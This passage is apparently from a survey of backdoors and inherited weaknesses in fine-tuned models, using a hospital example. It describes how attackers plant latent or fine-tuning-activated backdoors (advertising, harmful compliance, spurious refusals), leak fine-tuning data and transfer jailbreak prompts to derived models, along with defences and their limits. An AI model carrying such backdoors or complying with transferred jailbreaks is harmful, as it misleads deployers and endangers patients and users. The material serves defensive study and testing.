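Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence that a model can still recognise a trigger after it stops acting on it. They trained some agents to acknowledge the trigger and decline the harmful action. In all three models where they measured recognition, the agents recognised the trigger every time. After they trained a second backdoor out of another agent, the original trigger no longer produced the harmful action, but traces of it remained in the intermediate layers. It is unclear whether further training could reconnect such traces to the harmful action.

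### Removing a backdoor on purpose

If the hospital knew the trigger, it could add the trigger to ordinary reports, pair them with correct labels and train the model to ignore it. The poisoned behaviour would produce a high loss on these reports, so the gradients would work against it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes a more targeted method that modifies the weights so that the model answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. The method relies on the defender knowing both the trigger and how the attacker inserts it into a prompt. That is reasonable after somebody has published the details of an attack, but it does not help a hospital that only suspects one.

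Most other recent methods get around this by planting a second backdoor. Lin and colleagues install two known triggers and train the model to give them similar internal representations. In their experiments, the attacker's trigger then also tended to produce the defender's harmless output, much like the rerouting that Huang and colleagues observed. A final round of training restores the correct answers. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean data for the task, but doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or the hidden behaviour.

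This method reduced the success rates of the nine backdoors in the earlier table to between 0% and 9%, and accuracy on clean reviews stayed close to its original level. Fine-Mixing, the best of the competing methods, left average success rates of 9% to 27% across the three models. It also uses clean pretrained weights, which the hospital does not have if its only copy of the source model is the poisoned one. These are the strongest results among the methods that need no trigger, but most of the tests used short classification tasks with a fixed hidden output. A backdoor that wrote subtly bad medical advice might be harder to overwrite.

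Huang and colleagues tested the whole procedure on their agents, including the second stage, in which they trained the model to stop responding to the backdoor they had added. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor then worked in less than 5% of tests. Training the agent to carry on with its task achieved this in 21 of 22 runs, and training it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse did so in 14 of 18. Teaching the agent to ignore the trigger may therefore work better, though a difference this size could be due to chance. The agents lost about four percentage points on ordinary tasks with the first approach. It also worked in 19 of 21 cases in which the attacker had planted several backdoors together.

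Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, explain why removing one backdoor might disable another. They measured how a trigger changed a model's internal activations and compared the changes produced by different triggers with the same purpose, which was to make the model answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type and between 0.6 and 0.8 for different types, such as a word and a writing style. However different the triggers look, the model eventually has to do the same thing, which is to stop refusing. (The similarity might partly reflect the fact that the outputs were alike.)

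Their method plants a dummy backdoor with the same purpose as the suspected one, then removes it through further training. They report that this greatly reduces the unknown backdoor's success rate in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with little loss of general usefulness. Their main test used 99 harmful prompts, too few to rule out a remaining success rate of about 3%. The defender also has to know what the attacker wanted. The hospital could guess that an attacker would want the model to miss bleeds, but it would have to repeat the process for every other purpose it could think of.

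Bouger and colleagues tested how much removing one backdoor affects others with different purposes. Their eight backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative in tone, changed its capitalisation, or produced one of two fixed sentences. They trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time and tested all the others on 1,000 passages each, with one answer per passage. In Llama 3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing a fixed-sentence backdoor left it nearly unchanged.

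The spread was greatest when two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's backdoors. This would take far less work than searching for each trigger, but developers could not be sure that their backdoors resembled the attacker's.

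The hospital would have the same difficulty with any method that does not require the trigger. It could plant its own backdoor, remove it and confirm the removal, but this would be weak evidence that the method had also removed the attacker's backdoor. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, the two fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the other kinds had been removed.

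## Backdoors completed by the user's own fine-tuning

An attacker can also leave the backdoor in a source model unfinished, so that the trigger does nothing until the hospital unknowingly completes the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own clean data.

### A person the source model cannot name

In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) planted what they called a latent backdoor in a source model that recognised celebrities' faces. They altered the model so that a photo with a small square mark in the corner produced nearly the same internal features as the face of one other person, for whom the model had no label. A user who later trained the model to recognise that person would unknowingly complete the backdoor, and the model would then identify anyone whose photo carried the mark as that person.

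Suppose the hospital uses such a model to build a face-recognition lock for its pharmacy. It freezes the inherited layers and trains only a small classifier on photos of its staff. For simplicity, suppose the frozen layers turn each photo into two numbers. Anna's photos come out near (8, 2) and Ben's near (2, 8). The attacker's target, Carol, does not work there yet, but her photos would come out near (7, 7). The attacker's changes make any photo with the mark come out near (7, 7) too. A marked photo of Ben might give (6.8, 7.1).

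If the classifier picks the nearest person, it still identifies the marked photo as Ben, who is 4.9 away, compared with 5.2 for Anna. Then the hospital hires Carol and adds her photos. The marked photo is only 0.2 away from hers, so the lock now takes Ben for Carol. A different kind of classifier would not help. If f stands for the frozen layers and g for whatever the hospital trains on top of them, the system computes

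g(f(photo)),

and two photos with the same value of f get the same answer from every possible g. The marked photo only nearly matches Carol's, but a classifier that can recognise Carol in new photos has to treat nearby points alike.

Scanners that look for a suspicious label can't detect the backdoor in the source model, because the source model has no label for the target. But someone who knew the mark could probably tell that something was wrong even before Carol arrived, because a marked photo of Anna would also come out near (6.8, 7.1) and the classifier would call her Ben. Yao and colleagues' claim that no test of the source model can detect the backdoor is therefore probably too strong.

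In the main experiments, the attacker had at most 50 images of the target. After the user's training, the mark worked on 96.6% of handwritten digits and on 100% of traffic signs, faces and irises. Accuracy on unmarked images was about the same as with a clean source model, except on faces, where it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%. With a single image of the target, average success ranged from 47% on digits to 92% on faces. The attack also worked with pictures from everyday sources, with 100% success using phone photos of American stop signs and 99.8% using online portraits of a politician. When the experimenters targeted nine politicians at once, success fell to 60%.

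Latent backdoors work only if the frozen layers stay frozen. In the face model, the experimenters planted the link at the 14th of 16 layers, and the attack's success rate dropped to zero if the user trained any earlier layer. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2019, when Google's and Facebook's tutorials recommended retraining only the last layer and users with few images lost accuracy if they retrained more. Users now commonly choose full fine-tuning or adapters, which can both change the features.

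### Language models that change when fine-tuned

An attacker can also prepare for a user who retrains every weight. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, simulated the user's training while building the source model. They fine-tuned a temporary copy on general data, measured how strongly the copy showed an unwanted behaviour, and adjusted the original so that the next copy would show more of it. At the same time, they kept the original's behaviour close to that of a clean model. The resulting model behaves normally, but ordinary training tends to push it towards the unwanted behaviour. The attacker therefore relies on the user's training to produce the behaviour in the first place, rather than to strengthen an existing backdoor as in the previous section.

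In the main experiments, the behaviour needed no trigger in the input. Gloaguen and colleagues tested three behaviours: mentioning a fast-food brand in answers to ordinary questions, complying with harmful requests, and refusing ordinary questions with flimsy excuses. They then fine-tuned the models on clean public datasets. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed each behaviour, with the figure for an unpoisoned model in brackets.

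| Behaviour and model | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.1 (0.1) | 11.3 (0.0) | 27.5 (0.0) | 48.3 (0.0) |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.0) | 47.2 (0.0) | 65.3 (0.0) | 43.8 (0.0) |
| Harmful answers, Llama-3.2-1B | 14.2 (13.9) | 51.5 (10.6) | 82.8 (32.6) | 93.0 (19.8) | 73.6 (8.8) |
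| Harmful answers, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1 (4.4) | 55.5 (11.0) | 89.9 (42.7) | 94.7 (24.2) | 92.1 (22.5) |
| Refusals, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 (2.8) | 2.0 (4.0) | 0.7 (0.4) | 25.2 (3.1) | not tested |
| Refusals, Phi-2 | 4.6 (2.6) | 6.0 (5.6) | 8.7 (0.5) | 21.7 (6.3) | not tested |

Before fine-tuning, the poisoned models were hardly distinguishable from clean ones on these measures. Afterwards, the results depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on general instructions never activated the advertising or the refusals, probably because this data consists of ordinary questions with helpful answers, which contradict both behaviours. Fine-tuning on mathematics, which contradicts neither, activated all three behaviours.

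The attacker did not need to know the user's data, and guessing it correctly made the attack weaker. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared the attack four times, each time simulating the user's fine-tuning with a different dataset. In every case, the attack worked worst on users who trained on the same dataset as the simulation.

The poisoned models were also somewhat less capable. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the effect on benchmarks as small, but Phi-2's score on a set of science questions fell from 76.3% to 66.5% in the advertising experiment, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama's score on a programming test fell from 56.7% to 42.7% in the harmful-answers experiment. If the attacker presented the model as a plain copy of a known one, a user could notice such a loss by comparing it with the original. The attacker could avoid this comparison by presenting the model as new.

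The user's training method also affected the success rate. With the advertising model and medical questions, the standard set-up gave an average success rate of 43.6% over five runs. Training for five times as long lowered this to 31.1%, using LoRA lowered it to 8.8%, and doubling the step size lowered it to 0.6%. Only three of nine such variations left the rate above 10%, so the paper's claim of "strong robustness" to the user's choices is overstated. Still, a rate of 8.8% would put the advertisement in about one answer in eleven, and clean models never produced it after training on this dataset.

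The attack also worked to some extent with kinds of training that the attacker had not simulated. For example, preference training activated the advertising in 12% of answers. All these models had at most 3 billion parameters, because simulating the training takes a lot of computing power.

### Hidden triggers in image models

Advertising is easy to spot once it appears. A triggered backdoor that becomes active only after fine-tuning is harder to detect, because the user would have to test the fine-tuned model with the right trigger. Two recent attacks on image models create such backdoors, and they differ mainly in what the attacker has to know.

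In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the user's task. They altered CLIP, a widely used model that links images to text, by simulating fine-tuning on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. The user then adapted the model with LoRA to one of five other datasets, such as pictures of pets, flowers or food. The trigger, a faint pattern spread over the image, produced the attacker's label in less than 1% of images before the user's fine-tuning and in more than 98% afterwards on every dataset. Before that fine-tuning, the model also grouped triggered images with ordinary images of the same class, so even a tester who knew the trigger would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

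The claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the task needs qualifying, because a real attacker would have to guess at least one label in the user's model. The experimenters simply used the first class in each dataset as the target. The user's training was also light, with 16 images per class in the standard set-up. Li and colleagues report 96.5% success with full fine-tuning, but the attacker in that test had prepared the model with other classes from the user's own dataset, so the result does not show how well the attack survives full fine-tuning when the dataset is unknown.

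By contrast, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, assumed that the attacker could predict the kind of task and the target class, and had a small dataset for a similar task. In return, their backdoor had to survive full fine-tuning. They taught the model the task and the backdoor together, and then suppressed the backdoor before release. Clean fine-tuning brought it back. On a set of aerial photographs, the trigger produced the attacker's label in 0.01% of tests before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. (The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because at that stage the model recognised only 2% of the scenes, about what guessing among 45 classes would give.)

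In these image models, further training could revive a backdoor that had stopped working. The agent experiments of Huang and colleagues had left open whether this was possible.

One dataset consisted of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The attacker chose "no tumour" as the target label because a missed tumour can delay treatment. The user fine-tuned on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from a fourth. The fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image model, classified 92% of triggered slides as "no tumour".

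That figure includes slides that really had no tumour, which the model would have labelled that way without any trigger. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a stricter measure:

flip rate = (images that the trigger changes from another label to the target) / (images whose true label is not the target).

On this measure, the attack succeeded 72% of the time with ResNet-50 and 40% with DINOv2, a newer model. The distinction matters especially when there are only two labels. Jin and colleagues also tested the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues on the same slides, and it scored 57% on the usual measure but 2% on the stricter one. The latent backdoor had almost no effect, which fits the earlier finding that full fine-tuning destroys it.

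*Poison-then-Hide* also did better than an image version of Gloaguen and colleagues' attack, with a flip rate of 87% compared with 18% on a second set of aerial photographs. Gloaguen and colleagues designed their attack for language models, so this did not test the original. Jin and colleagues did not include *Dormant Backdoor* in their comparison. We can't tell from the two papers' success rates which attack is stronger, because the higher rates come mostly from LoRA with a few images per class and the lower ones mostly from full fine-tuning.

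### How much depends on the data

Jin and colleagues also found that their attack worked far less often when the user's images looked different from those used to prepare the model. They prepared a model with photographs of house numbers. The flip rate was 45% when the user fine-tuned on other house numbers, but 0.04% with handwritten digits, although the labels were the same ten digits. An attacker who knew that the hospital wanted to detect bleeding might still fail if the hospital's images or reports looked too different from the attacker's.

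Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor by accident. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) prepared models to misbehave after other common changes: quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory; pruning, which removes some of them; and merging, which combines the weights of two models. They did not prepare the models for fine-tuning, but they tested its effect on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One had a backdoor meant to make it answer in Chinese when a certain phrase appeared, and the other was meant to advertise a brand without any trigger. Before any changes to the weights, the first never switched to Chinese and the second advertised in 1% of its answers.

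They then fine-tuned each model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming questions and answers. The table gives success rates on 300 prompts.

| Training steps | Backdoor, WikiText | Backdoor, code | Advertising, WikiText | Advertising, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| 200 | 94% | 14% | 73% | 0% |
| 400 | 95% | 0% | 69% | 0% |
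| 1,000 | 87% | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 88% | 0% | 46% | 0% |

Zhan and colleagues suggest that the models had become sensitive to changes in their weights in general, but they leave open which data activates the behaviour. Whether a dataset is safe seems to depend on how the attacker prepared the model, which the user does not know. The same code dataset activated advertising in 11% of answers from one of the two models that Gloaguen and colleagues had prepared and in 47% from the other, so a user cannot assume that code is safe and encyclopedia articles are not.

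Quantization, pruning and merging activated the hidden behaviour more consistently. Zhan and colleagues tested 13 of these methods on four models with three behaviours each, and the success rate reached at least 20% in 137 of the 156 combinations. A hospital that has to shrink a model to fit its own computers could therefore fine-tune the model, test it, and then activate a backdoor by compressing it.

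### Testing after training

The hospital therefore cannot rely on safety tests of the source model, whether its own or the developer's. It has to test the derived model in the form it will deploy, and test it again after each update. Even if researchers published the trigger of a backdoor in a popular source model, a negative result on the source model would not rule out the backdoor in models derived from it, and a negative result on one derived model would not rule it out in another trained on different data.

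Repeating the tests is worthwhile even if nobody has attacked the source model. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a clean 3-billion-parameter Llama model on code raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4.4% to 42.7%.

The new tests have to cover more than the task, because if the hospital only measured how well its model found bleeds, it could miss advertising or harmful answers in other conversations. A behaviour without a trigger takes few tests to find. At the 8.8% rate seen with LoRA, a sample of 33 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one advertisement (1 − 0.912³³ ≈ 0.95). Someone would still have to read the answers and recognise the advertisement as odd.

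Gloaguen and colleagues point out that the hidden behaviours in their experiments emerged within a few hundred training steps, so a user could check for them early and stop training. They also suggest quantizing the source model or adding random noise to its weights, which needs less computation and may bring out the behaviour before training. A model that passes these checks may still contain a backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment with code, the backdoor was weakly active after 200 steps and gone by 400, but another attack's backdoor might be inactive early and appear later.

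None of this solves the problem of an unknown trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues also built a version of their advertising model that showed the behaviour only after fine-tuning and only when the prompt contained a keyword. A hospital that tested such a model after fine-tuning but without the keyword would find nothing, and would have to turn to scanning software.

A hospital that did find such a backdoor would have to test the model again after repairing it. Jin and colleagues tried to remove their backdoor by pruning units that were inactive on clean images. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 87% to 20%, but accuracy on aerial photographs fell from 93% to 62%. Further fine-tuning on clean data restored accuracy to 92% but also raised the backdoor's success rate to 48%.

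### Source models that leak the fine-tuning data

An attacker can also prepare a source model so that the fine-tuned model reveals the user's fine-tuning data. The hospital's model might then classify every report correctly and still reveal patients' information.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, tested whether an outsider who already had a record could find out if it was in the fine-tuning data. For a hospital, confirming that a patient's report was in the data could reveal that the patient had had a brain scan. In one experiment, they fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a small medical language model, on hospital notes to which they had added invented patients with rare diseases. They set the test to wrongly flag 1% of the records that were not in the data. It correctly identified 2.4% of the records that were in the data when the source model was clean, and 93.3% when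 the source model had been altered.

Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 people, of whom 100 are in the hospital's data. With the altered model, the test would flag about 93 of those 100 and nine of the other people, so 91% of those flagged would be in the data. With the clean model, it would flag about two of the 100 and nine of the others, so only about a fifth of those flagged would be in the data.

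The attacker does not have to know the exact records in advance. In an experiment with another small model and a different set of personal data, the test identified 87.4% of the records the attacker had prepared the source model for and 66.4% of similar records the attacker had not prepared it for, compared with 4.9% for a clean source model. These results probably overstate the danger to most patients, because each record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes it easier to memorise. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the 87.4% figure to 32.6%. A version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision reduced it to between 5% and 7%, but also slightly reduced model quality.

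Other attacks recover the fine-tuning data itself. Wen and colleagues cite work from the same year by Feng and Tramèr, who reconstructed fine-tuning examples when the attacker could inspect the derived model's weights. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) only had to send prompts to the derived model and read its answers. They tried to recover users' questions from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. In the best case under realistic conditions, they recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word. This rose to 94.9% when they knew the questions' opening words. The altered source models scored about as well as clean ones on a test of general knowledge.

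The questions in that study were general or financial. In a project like Emory's, the "question" is the radiology report and the answer is only a label, so the text an attacker could recover would be the patient's record. Zhang and colleagues trace the leak to a default setting, found in several popular training tools, that trains the model to predict the user's questions as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone should therefore remove much of the risk from this attack. Longer fine-tuning did not stop it. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any one example, stopped it only with a substantial loss of quality.

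These attackers all need some access to the derived model. A hospital that runs its model only on an internal network, as Bonn does, would keep most outsiders from querying it, but would lose that protection if it later published the model for other hospitals to use.

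## Jailbreaks and robustness passed from source to derived models

A derived model can inherit weaknesses even if nobody has tampered with its source model. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes Llama 3 into a chatbot for patients and keeps the finished weights private. An attacker can still download Llama 3, search for jailbreak prompts that work on it, and try them on the chatbot. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this works.

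### From a source model to its descendants

They took eight open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned each separately on five harmless public datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics problems). They then used a standard automated method to find jailbreak prompts for 100 harmful requests on each source model, and sent the prompts unchanged to its five derived models. Each model answered each prompt once, and another language model judged the answers. A prompt counted as transferring only if both the source and the derived model gave a harmful answer. Without jailbreak prompts, the source and derived models almost never complied with the requests.

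The table gives the percentage of requests for which the prompts worked, averaged over the five derived models where relevant. The last column gives results for a stronger attack that the team designed to transfer.

| Source model | Standard prompts, source | Standard prompts, derived models | Stronger prompts, derived models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 24% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
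| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48% | 17.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 64% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 72% | 39.6% | 85.6% |

Between 36% and 56% of the standard prompts that worked on a source model also worked on its derived models (the second column of figures divided by the first). So fine-tuning broke roughly half of them or more, but an attacker who starts with a few dozen working prompts would still have enough that work.

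The stronger prompts also worked on models the team had adapted in other ways. With LoRA, 66–85% transferred. Adding reinforcement learning from human preferences lowered the range to 54–76%. On two models with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 52–64%, though the team adapted those only with LoRA. Two people read 50 of the answers the judge had counted as harmful and found specific, usable content in 37 and vaguer harmful content in the other 13.

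These models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may be more robust. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, reports that the latest models resist jailbreaks substantially better than older ones, even older ones given extra safety training.

### Relatives and strangers

Tan and colleagues' main finding is that standard prompts work best on descendants of the model used to make them. In one comparison, they optimised a set of prompts jointly on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. It worked for 40.2% of requests on Llama-2-7B's descendants, but for only 0.6% to 21.8% on the descendants of the other seven models. The lowest figure was for descendants of Llama-2-13B, which Meta released in the same series as Llama-2-7B. Inheriting the weights therefore seems to matter more than sharing a developer and a design, although Llama-2-13B's descendants were also the hardest to attack with prompts made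 on their own source.

The stronger prompts often worked on more than 60% of requests even when the target was derived from a different source model than the one they were made on. Prompts made on Qwen-7B worked better on models derived from DeepSeek than on those derived from Qwen. Avoiding a source model with known jailbreaks would therefore only partly protect the hospital.

An attacker can develop prompts on one model and try them on any related model, even though a source model does not inherit weaknesses from the models derived from it. Tan and colleagues made prompts on one fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B and found that they worked moderately well on other fine-tuned versions. An attacker targeting one hospital's model could therefore practice on a model published by another hospital, if both were derived from the same source.

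Researchers had found a similar pattern in image models years earlier. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) altered pictures of handwritten digits to fool one network, then tested them on another. With the largest alterations, a network fine-tuned from the first classified only 17.5% of the pictures correctly. Accuracy was 70.6% when both networks were fine-tuned from a third, and over 80% when they had no common ancestor. In a further test, the altered pictures transferred better when the source and derived models had more similar tasks. More recently, *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes an attacker who uses a public model to make altered images that fool models built from it, even after fine-tuning.

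### Predicting which prompts will transfer

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the source model's internal states can be used to predict which prompts will transfer. As a network processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The team recorded these lists from the source model for prompts based on 400 harmful requests, and noted which prompts also worked on each derived model. They then trained a linear classifier on the results for four derived models and tested its predictions on the fifth. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold.

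For Llama-2-7B, the predictions of whether a prompt would transfer were right at least about 75% of the time from roughly the 15th layer onwards. They remained accurate when the fifth model had been trained on mathematics and the other four had not. So whether a prompt transfers depends partly on something already present in the source model, which an attacker can measure without access to the target.

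The 75% score is hard to judge without knowing what guessing would score. In a companion experiment on predicting which prompts work on the source model at all, the team tested equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would score 50%. The team does not say whether the transfer experiment was balanced in the same way. If most prompts in that test failed to transfer, a classifier could have scored well by always predicting failure. The signal is probably real, because the team later selected layers that predicted better than chance in a statistical test, but its strength is uncertain.

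Successful prediction also does not show what causes a prompt to transfer. Prompts that work by a wide margin on the source model might produce distinctive internal states and also be more likely to keep working after small changes to the weights, in which case the classifier would be detecting the margin.

The team's own results show that accurate prediction does not establish cause. They used several kinds of classifier to guide the stronger attack. Two non-linear classifiers were the most accurate, at 80.5% and 82.7%, but the resulting prompts transferred for only 2% and 3% of requests. The linear classifier was 77.4% accurate, and its prompts transferred for 69%. This is some evidence that the linear pattern plays a part in transfer. However, the linear classifier's prompts were also much better at jailbreaking the source model itself, so they may have transferred more often simply because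 they succeeded there by a wider margin.

### Rearranging the weights before fine-tuning

Existing defences did little against the stronger prompts. A filter for unnatural-looking text stopped none of them. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered the transfer rate from 69.6% to 66.6% for Llama-2-7B and from 67.2% to 51.6% for Gemma-7B.

Tan and colleagues propose a defence called PGP-Guard, in which the user secretly changes the source model's weights before fine-tuning in ways that don't affect its answers. The hospital would shuffle the hidden units, as a dishonest vendor might do to defeat a lineage test. It would also rescale pairs of weight matrices in the attention layers so that their product stays the same, for example by doubling the numbers in one matrix and halving those in the other.

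After fine-tuning, the stronger prompts transferred for 16% to 34% of requests with the defence and 63% to 89% without it. The defence had little effect on performance in tests on models derived from Llama-2-7B. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it. The share of generated programs with valid syntax fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming dataset and from 100% to 96.1% on the other.

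Any protection from the defence must arise during fine-tuning, because until then the rearranged model gives exactly the same answers as the original, and every jailbreak prompt works equally well on both. Shuffling should contribute almost nothing, because the training algorithm treats hidden units the same way regardless of order. Rescaling could matter, since a training step of a given size has a larger relative effect on a weight that the user has halved. The published results are for both changes together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

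The remaining risk is also considerable, since success rates of 16% to 34% are similar to those of the standard prompts on unprotected models. And the defence assumes that the hospital's weights stay private, because anyone who had them could search for jailbreak prompts directly on the derived model.

### Inheriting robustness

A source model can also pass on something useful. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss L low even for the worst small change to each input. In symbols, it minimises the average over the training data of

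max L(x + δ, y; θ), taken over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x is an image, y its correct label and ε the largest change allowed. Finding the worst change for every image often makes training ten times slower or more, so a user with limited money and data would much rather inherit the result.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, tested whether a derived model inherits robustness from its source. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and then adapted it to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 using only clean pictures. When they froze everything except the last layer, the derived model classified 17.7% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 0.0% for a model derived in the same way from an ordinary source. The robust source itself scored only 22.8% on attacked pictures from its own task.

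Freezing layers preserves robustness, just as it preserved the latent backdoor, because fine-tuning leaves those layers unchanged. If a small change to a picture barely changes the frozen layers' output, the new classifier will usually give the same answer, even though it was never trained on attacked pictures.

Robustness disappeared when more of the network could change. Shafahi and colleagues divided their networks into 17 blocks and retrained them on clean pictures, starting from the output end. Retraining the last few blocks did no harm, but beyond a certain point robustness dropped suddenly. They then let all the layers move but added a penalty for moving the features away from those of the source:

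total loss = loss on the new task + λ × (distance between new and old features).

A larger λ holds the features closer to their original values. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
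| Frozen features | 72.1% | 17.7% |

With λ at 0.005, the model kept all the robustness of the frozen version and was seven percentage points more accurate on clean images. But a user who tuned λ for clean accuracy alone would choose the first row and lose almost all the robustness.

The new task affected robustness even when the features were frozen. Shafahi and colleagues trained a robust source on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and retrained only its last layer. Accuracy under attack was 25.2% on the same classes and 15.9% on the other half. Adversarial training on the new task gave more robust models when there was plenty of data, but inheriting robustness from the source worked better overall when there were only a few images per class.

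### Robust sources and accurate descendants

Accuracy is another reason to choose a robust source. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that on 12 image datasets, models derived from adversarially trained sources were about as accurate as those derived from ordinary sources, or more accurate, although the robust sources were less accurate on their original task. With full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, for example, models from robust sources scored 89.2%, compared with 86.2% for models from ordinary sources.

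This result concerns accuracy on clean images and does not show that the derived models stayed robust. A user who fine-tunes all of a robust source model might gain accuracy and lose the robustness without noticing. The best accuracy also often came from source models that were only modestly robust. On the ten datasets other than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best ε tended to be about ten times smaller than on those two.

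### Recent evidence on images

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured robustness throughout fine-tuning, not only at the end. They adapted a standard image model to five datasets in seven ways. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after some 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached roughly 90% within 1,000 steps. The source model had only ordinary training and the attacks were very slight, so this doesn't test inherited robustness, but it suggests that continuing to fine-tune for a little more accuracy can reduce whatever robustness a model has.

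No fine-tuning method was best on every dataset. Changing only the bias terms, a tiny fraction of the weights, gave the best balance of accuracy and robustness on simple datasets. On harder ones, small adapters near the attention layers did better than full fine-tuning or retraining the last layer. The number of trainable weights alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well a method does.

Li and colleagues also offer a calculation to explain why full fine-tuning should make a model more fragile. Their simple classifier adds up d weakly informative features, and fine-tuning updates k of its weights. For 99% accuracy, they conclude, each feature's strength η must satisfy

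η ≥ 2.33/√(k + d),

so updating more weights would let the classifier rely on weaker features, which an attacker can disturb more easily. The calculation contains an error. In its version of full fine-tuning, every weight simply doubles. This doubles the total but never changes its sign, so the classifier gives the same answers as before and needs features of the same strength. The measurements do not depend on this argument.

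*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also supports the earlier finding about frozen layers. It compared many source models and found that those most vulnerable on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were generally also the most vulnerable after users retrained only the last layer. A user who plans to freeze the other layers can therefore learn a good deal about the derived model's vulnerability by testing the source.

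*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies the extreme case of freezing, in which simplified transformers learn a new task only from examples in the input and no weights change. Adversarial pretraining makes them robust on tasks that were not in their training, while ordinary pretraining cannot achieve the best possible robustness even with unlimited examples. This is a mathematical result about a much simpler system than a commercial model.

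If the source model is not robust, a user may be able to protect it by cleaning up each input before the model processes it. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) trains a separate network to do this, which improved robustness on the user's task without access to the source's weights.

### Safety training in language models

For language models, the closest evidence concerns safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but usually isn't adversarial training in the sense above. Safety training can be fragile. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama-2 chat models on ordinary tasks made them substantially easier to jailbreak. On a test of ethical judgement under jailbreak instructions, their error rate rose above 90% in several cases.

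Tan and colleagues' fine-tuned models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests, unlike the clean Llama model that Gloaguen and colleagues had trained on code. The studies used different models, tests and training settings. Tan and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data with small steps, which may have left more of the safety training intact. Fine-tuning also did not make their models harder to attack, since the standard method worked about as often when run directly on the fine-tuned models as on the source models.

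Fine-tuning on suitable data can also add robustness. The survey *SoK* describes training two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Attack success fell by 27.9% on average on HarmBench and by 26.1% on a new set of requests, so the added robustness extended beyond the benchmark.

### Which is easier to lose

When fine-tuning can change every weight, a model seems to lose robustness more easily than it loses a weakness. In Tan and colleagues' main experiments, at least a third of the standard jailbreak prompts that worked on the source model still worked after full fine-tuning. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, accuracy under attack fell from 17.6% to 0.6% once fine-tuning could freely change the features. The two studies used different kinds of models and attacks, so the exact figures are not comparable.

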